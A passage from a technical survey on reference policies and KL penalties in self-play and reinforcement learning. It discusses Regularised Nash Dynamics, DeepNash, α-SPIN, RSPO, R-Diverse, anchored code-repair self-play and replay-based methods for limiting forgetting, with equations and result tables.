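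They did test the trained solver on nine benchmarks outside the training tasks, which gives some indication of whether it lost older abilities. It averaged 34.7%, compared with 34.1% before training. But models trained with three other methods scored between 33.1% and 34.1%, so there was little forgetting for the penalty to prevent.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

A program can also leave the reference in place until the agents have settled, then replace it. Regularised Nash Dynamics does this to remove the exploitable bias that a fixed reference leaves behind. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

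1. Change the rewards so that each player pays a penalty of λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) for its action a and receives the penalty that its opponent pays. One player's gain is still the other's loss.
2. Let the players learn until they settle on the equilibrium of this penalised game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference and start again.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example with λ = 0.5, a fixed reference leaves the learner at the first solution in this table. Replacing the reference produces the rest:

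| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors | KL from the equilibrium | Best response wins per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | 0.145 | 0.40 |
| 1st solution | (0.449, 0.367, 0.184) | 0.067 | 0.27 |
| 2nd solution | (0.316, 0.440, 0.244) | 0.029 | 0.12 |
| 3rd solution | (0.273, 0.404, 0.323) | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 4th solution | (0.286, 0.347, 0.367) | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 5th solution | (0.318, 0.316, 0.366) | 0.002 | 0.05 |
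| 10th solution | (0.331, 0.337, 0.332) | 0.00003 | 0.006 |

The solutions still circle from rock toward paper and then scissors, but they spiral inward. Exploitability can rise slightly along the way, as it does at the third solution, while the divergence from the equilibrium falls every time. For a symmetric game like this one, the reverse-KL formula explains why. Let π* be an equilibrium of the original game, τ the current reference and π the new solution. Then

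$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tau)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)-\frac{u(\pi^*,\pi)}{\lambda},$$

where u(π*,π) is the average result of the equilibrium strategy against the new solution. An equilibrium strategy never loses on average, so the last term can only reduce the divergence. Every replacement therefore brings the policy closer to the equilibrium by at least KL(π‖τ), the distance it has just moved.

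Progress stops only when the solution is the same as the reference. The penalty is then zero and has no gradient, so no action can earn more than another, and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game. Training with a fixed reference does not guarantee this.

Perolat and colleagues keep λ constant. A larger λ makes each penalised game quicker to solve but requires more replacements of the reference. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each replacement removes 83% of the remaining distance with λ = 0.1, 35% with λ = 0.5 and 13% with λ = 1.

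### DeepNash and NashDreamer

Perolat and colleagues used this method to build DeepNash, an agent that learned the board game Stratego without any human games. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as Go's, which is too many to train on exploitability directly.

The first reference was a random policy. After a fixed number of learning steps, the program treated the current policy as an approximate solution and made it the next reference. It shifted gradually from the old penalty to the new one so that the rewards did not change suddenly. The network gave every move some probability, which caused occasional blunders, so the researchers removed very unlikely moves late in training and again during play.

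DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the games site Gravon, which put it third in the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. These measurements of playing strength are consistent with the theory that the method approaches an equilibrium, but they include no matches against DeepNash's past versions and no results for a version trained with a fixed reference.

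Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compared Regularised Nash Dynamics with magnetic mirror descent, which used a fixed uniform policy as its reference in their experiments. They ran each algorithm both on games from the real simulator and inside NashDreamer, their system that learns a model of the game and trains agents partly on imagined play. The table gives the sum of the two players' estimated exploitabilities after 30,000 training batches, averaged over ten runs, with a margin of two standard deviations. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid simultaneously.

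| Training | Reference | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | Fixed, uniform | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| Simulator only | Moving | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| NashDreamer | Fixed, uniform | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| NashDreamer | Moving | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

The moving reference did much better than the fixed one in Goofspiel but worse in Battleship. Magnetic mirror descent also converged faster in the smaller games. The theory concerns where each algorithm ends up, while the experiment compares them after limited training. In Battleship, most of the estimates were still falling, so the bias from a fixed reference may not yet have been the main obstacle.

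Besides the reference, the two algorithms differ in where they apply the penalty (one in the reward, the other in the policy update) and in their other settings. The exploitability estimates are only lower bounds. Holeček and Lisý know of no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when its reference changes, so replacing its reference during training would not automatically bring the same guarantee.

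### Resets when training stalls

Single-agent training of language models has no changing opponent, but the reference can still become outdated. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a small model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They started from a model that could already reason step by step and used a reverse KL penalty toward it with λ = 0.0001. They found that as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates.

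The way the program estimates the divergence may explain how such a small λ can matter. For each sampled output, it computes x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference's probability divided by the current model's. If the model produces a word to which it assigns a probability of 0.01% and the reference assigns 90%, then x is 9,000 and the estimate is about 8,990. Multiplying by λ gives about 0.9, roughly the size of a typical advantage in this kind of training.

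The researchers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model whenever test scores fell sharply or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage of training without such a reset, the score on a set of programming-contest problems dropped abruptly. After a reset, with the other training settings unchanged, scores continued to rise. The full training run had eight stages and several resets, and the final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the original in mathematics and 13.9 points higher in programming.

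Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each parameter change. Stale averages can destabilise training, so the recovery can't be attributed to the new reference alone. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 16. The experiment supports the combined reset as a practical way to keep a long run going, but it does not measure what the model forgot.

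### References saved after a skill is lost

Resetting the reference after scores have fallen is risky because the new reference may already play worse than the old one. The earlier example of a defence that needs 40 correct moves works 67% of the time if the agent plays each move correctly with probability 0.99, but only 13% of the time at 0.95. If the agent has fallen to 0.95, a penalty toward the old reference pulls it back toward 0.99, whereas a penalty toward a new reference saved at that point discourages any recovery.

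Lin (2026) reports a possible example in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on programming problems in three successive 50-step campaigns. Each later campaign started from the model the previous one had produced, and the penalty pulled toward that same model. The table shows the share of problems solved at the start, peak and end of each campaign.

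| Penalty | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% → 100% → 6% | 63% → 96% → 75% | 69% → 100% → 22% |
| λ = 0.05 | 25% → 100% → 7% | 56% → 100% → 10% | 75% → 94% → 8% |
| λ raised from 0.01 to 0.03 | 31% → 100% → 0% | 63% → 100% → 6% | 63% → 100% → 0% |

The second campaign ended at 75% without a penalty and at 10% or less with one. Lin concludes that the penalty prevented the model from recovering by holding it to its degraded state.

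The experiment gives reason to be cautious about degraded references, but with one reported result for each setting, it doesn't prove how much harm they do. The models with a penalty still reached 100% during the second campaign, so the degraded reference didn't stop them from solving the problems, although it may have lowered their scores later. Every model also collapsed in the first campaign, when the reference was undamaged. And a model that ended the first campaign at 7% began the second at 56%, which suggests that the score at any one step is very noisy or that the problems had changed.

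A related test by Lin supports choosing snapshots by performance. Lin took three snapshots from a longer run whose performance peaked at about step 50, and trained each for another 20 steps. The snapshot from step 50 ended at 81%, the one from step 100 at 77%, and the one from step 150 at zero. Lin used these snapshots as starting points, not references, but a program that saves the best recent policy as its reference would avoid both problems with little extra overhead. In self-play, identifying the best policy would also require matches against old opponents.

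### No guarantee for the oldest strategies

Suppose a reference plays an action 20% of the time, and the action now returns 0.1 less than the best one. With λ = 0.1 under reverse KL, a frozen reference keeps the action's probability at 7.4% or higher, however long training continues.

This minimum applies only until the reference is next replaced, which sets a new minimum based on the lower probability. If nothing else changes and the agent settles before each replacement, the minimum is 2.7% under the second reference and 0.0009% under the tenth. The agent's limited moves away from each reference add up, so against fixed opponents, ten successive references of strength λ lead to the same policy as a single frozen one of strength λ/10.

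A moving reference also can't restore behavior it has lost. If the opponents change until the old action is as good as any other, a frozen reference draws the agent back to playing it 20% of the time, while the latest snapshot draws the agent back only to what it was doing recently. The slow networks in policy consolidation delay this loss but don't prevent it, since even the slowest keeps following the others.

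Regularised Nash Dynamics protects an agent against its past versions by training it toward a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent that reaches the equilibrium doesn't lose to its past versions on average, even though it retains none of their strategies.

A program can keep the original reference and add a moving one, as Han and colleagues did late in training their StarCraft agent. If both penalties are reverse KL and the policy settles, the moving reference comes to match the policy, and its penalty no longer has any effect. Only the original penalty then affects the final policy, so the old minimum probabilities apply again and the policy is again biased toward the original reference's mistakes.

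## Frozen references in language-model training

Language models usually start reinforcement learning with many skills that the training does not reward. A frozen copy of the starting model contains those skills, so it is the usual reference policy. But the copy contains nothing the model learns later, and self-play is meant to keep teaching the model new things.

### Preference games and pairs of roles

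For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action can be a whole answer. In a preference game, two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a separate preference model estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that answer y is better than answer y′. The two copies' chances of winning add up to one, so one copy's gain is the other's loss. At the equilibrium, no other way of answering would beat the model's answers more than half the time on average.

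Preferences can form a strategic cycle. For example, a preference model might favour detailed answers over short ones, cautious answers over detailed ones, and short answers over cautious ones. Many training methods give each answer a single score and derive preferences from the difference between two scores, which rules out cycles, as a rating does in a transitive game.

Self-play can also pair two different roles. For example, a task-setter writes problems for a solver to attempt, or one model puts bugs into a program and another repairs them. The task-setter usually gets the most reward when the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Because the solver practises on the task-setter's problems, an old opponent in this kind of self-play is an earlier task-setter or the problems it wrote.

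A model can lose general skills while still beating its earlier versions, or keep those skills and start losing to an earlier version. For example, a chat model trained on requests for advice might beat all its earlier versions at giving advice but forget how to do arithmetic, because no training prompt asks for any. Another model might keep its arithmetic but give advice that loses to the version from round two. Benchmarks detect the loss of general skills, but only matches against saved versions detect losses to earlier opponents. A penalty toward the pretrained reference directly addresses only the loss of general skills, because that reference can do arithmetic but never learned the round-two advice.

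### α-SPIN and mixtures of past models

In SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, a model learns to tell human answers from its own. Each round takes prompts and human answers from a dataset, and the previous version of the model writes a competing answer to each prompt. For a human answer h and a generated answer g, the new version minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(h)}{\tau(h)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(g)}{\tau(g)}\right),$$

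where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the human answer relative to the generated one. It comes from an objective with a reverse KL penalty toward τ, which in SPIN is the previous version, so the reference moves every round.

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, added a fixed reference, the base model from which training started. Their method, α-SPIN, replaces the single divergence with

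$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{previous}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here α sets how the penalty is divided between the two references, not its overall strength. As with any pair of reverse KL penalties, the sum acts like one penalty toward the normalised geometric mean of the references. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the previous version gives the first one 50% of the time but the base model gives it only 0.1% of the time. The combined reference gives it 41% of the time with α = 0.95 and 20% with α = 0.8. Even a small weight on the base model therefore noticeably affects answers that the base model hardly ever gives.

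The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for three rounds. With α below 0.8, the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much from round to round, so they reported results only for α = 0.95. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, α-SPIN seemed to do better than SPIN, mainly on humanities and science questions. Three rounds are too few to show any long-term stabilising effect, because at α = 0.95 what the model learned in one round still has 86% of its original weight three rounds later.

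Alami and colleagues also varied which past versions write the competing answers, much as game researchers vary the opponent pool. These are average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Who writes the competing answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Previous two versions | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

In the first round, the base model writes all the competing answers in both settings, so any difference between their scores is noise. The averages differ by only 0.02 points, but the scores on a test of school arithmetic differ by 1.1. By the third round, the mixture leads by 3.1 points on that test, which accounts for more than half of its lead in the average. The mixture's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falls by about half a point over the three rounds. Drawing the answers from all past versions changes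 the MT-Bench results only slightly.

These experiments measure general skills. The researchers used past models only to generate answers that the new model was trained to reject, and they never compared the final model's answers with those of earlier versions.

### RSPO and the choice of divergence

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, studied a preference game with a frozen reference and compared several penalties. If π_t is the current model, each round minimises

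$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right]^2+\lambda R(\pi,\tau).$$

The first part makes an answer more probable if it beats the current model's answers more than half the time. The second part, R, can be reverse KL divergence, forward KL divergence, a mixture of the two, or χ² divergence, which penalises answers that are rare under the reference even more heavily than reverse KL does. Without R, the method is SPPO, an existing self-play method. The researchers use the theory of magnetic mirror descent to prove that an idealised version converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

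They wanted a penalty mainly because preference models make mistakes, especially on answers unlike the reference policy's. Suppose a preference model wrongly favours a bad kind of answer over ordinary ones 70% of the time, and the reference gives such answers once in 10,000. A bad answer's win rate is then 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary one's, whichever kind of answer the opponent gives. At the equilibrium under reverse KL, the model gives bad answers 0.5% of the time if the penalty's weight λ is 0.05, but almost always if λ is 0.01.

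In the main experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on about 60,000 prompts, with a third of them in each of three rounds. For every prompt, the model wrote five answers and a small preference model compared them. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed model. The win rates correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers:

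| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Similarity of answers after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| χ² | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The untrained model had a win rate of 17.1%. The last column measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more varied answers. The model trained with the mixed penalty was behind SPPO after the first round but well ahead after the third.

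Tang and colleagues also ran SPPO for nine rounds to check whether it just needed more training. It scored highest after round three, at 29.2%, and got worse in later rounds. The test uses a fixed opponent, so the later models had lost some of their ability to beat it. They had probably learned to produce answers that score well under the preference model used in training, which rates answers differently from the test. A reverse KL penalty reduced the decline.

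The gain from 28.5% to 35.4% is large, but it partly reflects tuning. The researchers chose the type and strength of the penalty separately for each base model but left SPPO at its default settings. The gains were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (38.8% to 43.7%) and for Gemma-2B (50.5% to 51.8%). With a much larger preference model, the penalty added only 0.44 points. This would make sense if the penalty mainly protects against the preference model's errors, since a larger one should make fewer.

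The results are weak evidence about which direction of KL better preserves old behaviour. Forward KL has an advantage when the reference gives an answer that the current model has almost abandoned. But the forward penalty in this table uses answers sampled from the current model, which rarely include an abandoned one, and the program clips extreme values when one does appear. In this form, a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter and lowered the uncorrected win rate. The study did not test any final model against its own earlier versions.

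### Task-setters that return to old questions

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a different failure in R-Zero, a method in which one language model, the task-setter, writes mathematics questions and another, the solver, answers them. The solver attempts each question several times. The task-setter's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so it is highest when s is one half. The solver then trains on questions of suitable difficulty, treating its own most common answer as correct.

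R-Zero also penalises the task-setter for similar questions, but it compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. The task-setter can avoid the penalty by changing the story around a problem or by returning to questions from an earlier round. When GPT-4o was used to identify repeats, the share of new questions that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% over five rounds. GPT-4o was instructed to count borderline cases as repeats, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

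The solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 before self-play training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. A model twice as large started at 49.2, peaked at 54.7, and fell only to 53.1 by round five.

R-Diverse stores all earlier questions and penalises the task-setter for repeating them. To detect repeats that are worded differently, it has another model write code that solves each question, then compares the code. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can therefore count as the same question as one about cars and motorcycles. The solver also trains on old questions, which make up 30% of its training data.

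With these changes, the smaller model's score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five. Removing the memory component, which includes the penalty for old questions and the replay, lowered the final score by 3.0 points, while removing only the replay lowered it by 1.4. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%.

Li and colleagues also tested each solver on 200 questions from each round's task-setter, with GPT-4o supplying the correct answers. This is as close as any of these studies comes to a test against old opponents:

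| Questions from | Base model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Round 2 | 44.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 56.5% |
| Round 4 | 40.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

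The last solver did better than the first on every set, and no solver scored more than 1.5 points below the previous one. With 200 questions, a drop that small could easily be due to chance, so the solvers show little sign of forgetting. There is no such table for R-Zero, so it's unclear whether its solver forgot how to answer old questions or learned something harmful from its own wrong answers.

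The R-Diverse runs also included a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 for both roles. No experiment varied the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Such a penalty would not obviously stop a task-setter from repeating itself, because a reference that often writes puzzles about counting legs and wheels pulls the task-setter toward writing more of them.

### Bugs that no programmer would write

Self-play for program repair has a similar weakness. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model as both a generator and a fixer. The generator edits a correct program so that it fails at least one automated test. The fixer sees the faulty program and the test results and tries to repair the program. The generator earns its full reward when one to three of the fixer's four attempts succeed, and the fixer is rewarded for passing the tests.

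The tests show whether an edit breaks a program, but not whether a person would make such a mistake. As training went on, the generator's bugs became harder for a frozen fixer to repair, and the fixer got better at repairing bugs from a frozen generator. But on realistic bugs, the fixer improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs written by people.

The researchers' remedy is an "anchor" of 900 example bugs from people and language models. In some training episodes, the fixer repairs one of these instead of a generated bug. The generator also gets an extra reward when its edit resembles the closest examples, as measured by a model that represents code as vectors. Neither part of the remedy uses a reference policy or a KL penalty.

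The final test used 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty versions. One had a bug written by a person, one was a language model's failed solution that a person had edited, and two were failed solutions from the models Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the share of bugs that each fixer repaired on its only attempt:

| Training | Human | Edited by a human | Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
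|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Fixer only, with a frozen generator | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. Mixing in example bugs alone added only 0.4 points, and the similarity reward alone added 1.8, so most of the gain came from using both together. The fixer-only runs also included the example bugs, but their generator could not adapt, and they gained little.

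Performance on human bugs declined during training, but this table doesn't show the decline because the researchers used a validation set to choose which snapshot to report. The reported self-play model repaired more human bugs than the untrained model did, and anchoring added only 1.3 points on those bugs, or fewer than two tasks. The clearest benefits of anchoring were on failed solutions from language models and in keeping performance stable later in training.

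Choi and colleagues tested whether the decline came from making one network learn both roles. Ordinary self-play repaired 31.7% of human bugs with a shared network and 28.5% with two separate ones. Both are far below the untrained model's 58.3%. They are also far below the 63.7% in the table, perhaps because they come from later snapshots. Separate networks did not help, so interference between the roles is not the main cause. The fixer gets worse because its training bugs become less like those in the test.

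A KL penalty toward the starting model might slow this drift, but it would pull the generator toward bugs the starting model invents, which may not resemble human ones. Choosing the examples gives more control. When the examples included only human bugs, the fixer repaired 67.5% of the human bugs in the test, the highest rate of any model the researchers trained. However, it repaired only about 11% of the failed solutions from each language model.

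### Single-agent measurements of the penalty

The clearest measurements of how a KL penalty affects forgetting in language models come from single-agent training. Shen and colleagues measured how much the success rate on each problem rose from its starting value to its peak, and how much it had fallen from that peak by the end of training.

Their main remedy for forgetting was replay. The program stores every successful answer and adds a term to the objective that keeps stored answers probable:

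$$J_{\text{replay}}=J+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\left[\frac{\ln\pi(y)}{\text{length of }y}\right].$$

Replay samples problems with low recent success rates more often, but waits before repeating the same problem. Raising the probability of stored answers also reduces the forward KL divergence from the stored answers to the model. Replay therefore works like a forward KL penalty toward a record of past successes, and this record grows as the model learns.

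In this table, "coverage" means the share of test problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Task and model | Training | Rise to best | Later fall | Final accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | None | – | – | 23.7 | 77.3 |
| | Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| | Replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
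| Programming, Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | – | 23.8 | 80.8 |
| | Standard | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
| | Replay | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6 | 77.9 |
| Letter-for-digit puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | None | – | – | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| | Standard | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| | Replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

In mathematics, standard training lost more than half of what it had gained, although average accuracy still rose by 10.7 points. In the puzzles, it lost almost nothing because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. Little forgetting can therefore mean that a model learned little.

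A best success rate estimated from a limited number of attempts tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favors lucky results. The researchers describe a check that uses half of the attempts to select the best snapshot and the other half to measure its success rate. On average, this check can only underestimate forgetting. It still showed considerable losses on mathematics problems from the training set itself, but little loss on programming problems.

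They then compared replay with a reverse KL penalty toward the starting model, at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. In mathematics, both strengths limited the models' gains, and the models still lost more than with replay. Neither matched replay in final accuracy or coverage. In programming, λ = 0.01 preserved most of the starting model's coverage but sharply limited the gains.

Much of this difference comes from the starting models. They could solve more than 80% of the programming problems within 64 attempts, so the reference could already produce most of the solutions worth keeping. They could solve only 60% to 77% of the mathematics problems. When a model learns to solve a problem that the reference cannot, the penalty pulls it away from the new solution, whereas replay stores that solution.

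The penalty also did not reliably protect against large updates. In mathematics, standard training collapsed at the two highest learning rates the researchers tried. Adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this, while training with replay stayed stable. The model trained with the penalty at half the highest learning rate gained less and forgot more than the model trained with replay at the highest rate.

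These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Replaying old answers would also be harder in self-play, because a stored answer that beat one opponent may lose to the next, whereas a correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct.

### Divergence as a predictor of lost general skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how learning one task damages unrelated skills, again with a single agent. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some models learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating supplied answers. They then tested the language models on general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

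Reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better at the same level of success on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task alone. In language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the size of the weights and several other candidates did not predict forgetting consistently.

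Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Suppose the original network gives an image of an even digit these probabilities: 10% for 0, 20% for 2, 40% for 4, 5% each for 6 and 8, and 20% for the odd digits together. The network can become fully accurate on this image by dropping the odd labels and keeping the even ones in proportion, at a reverse KL of 0.22 from the original network. Answering 0 every time would also be correct, but at a reverse KL of 2.30.

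Reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Supplied labels may require a more distant solution. In this experiment, divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. When the researchers supplied the labels that achieved full accuracy with the least divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far training moved the policy, rather than on the type of algorithm.

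None of the reinforcement-learning runs included a KL penalty, so these results do not measure the effect of one. They make it plausible that a penalty on the new task also protects unrelated skills, and they suggest that a model can often learn a task without moving far. But the same divergence can't explain the loss of a skill learned after the reference was frozen, because losing that skill may bring the model closer to the reference.

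### Which prompts and answers to penalise

Divergence from the reference on the new task predicts damage elsewhere, which is useful because nobody can list everything that a pretrained model can do. But a penalty computed only on new-task prompts restrains the behaviour that training is meant to change, as in the earlier example with two openings. A program can instead compute the penalty on unrelated prompts, where moving away from the reference earns no reward. The frozen model can supply probabilities for any prompt, so the program doesn't need the original training data, but it does need prompts on which damage to the old skills would show up.

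A designer can also limit the penalty to some answers. Shen and colleagues point out that the ordinary penalty covers the model's success rate as well as the way it writes both correct and incorrect answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the reference with probability p₀, the reverse KL divergence splits into

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}+p\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\tau_c)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\tau_w),$$

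where π_c and τ_c are the two models' distributions over correct answers, and π_w and τ_w are those over wrong answers.

The first two terms penalise the model for any change in its success rate, even an improvement. This part of the penalty is small. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ = 0.01, raising the success rate from 5% to 90% adds 2.4 to the divergence and 0.024 to the penalty. Changes in wording can add much more. In an answer of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), an average divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 50, which adds 0.5 to the penalty.

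Keeping only the third term would limit the penalty to correct answers. The model could then succeed more often and drop the reference's mistakes without being penalized, while the penalty would still encourage it to keep a range of correct solutions. But this term is multiplied by p, so it shrinks as the model stops solving the problem and gives no protection once the skill is lost. The replay loss on a stored answer instead grows as the answer's probability falls.
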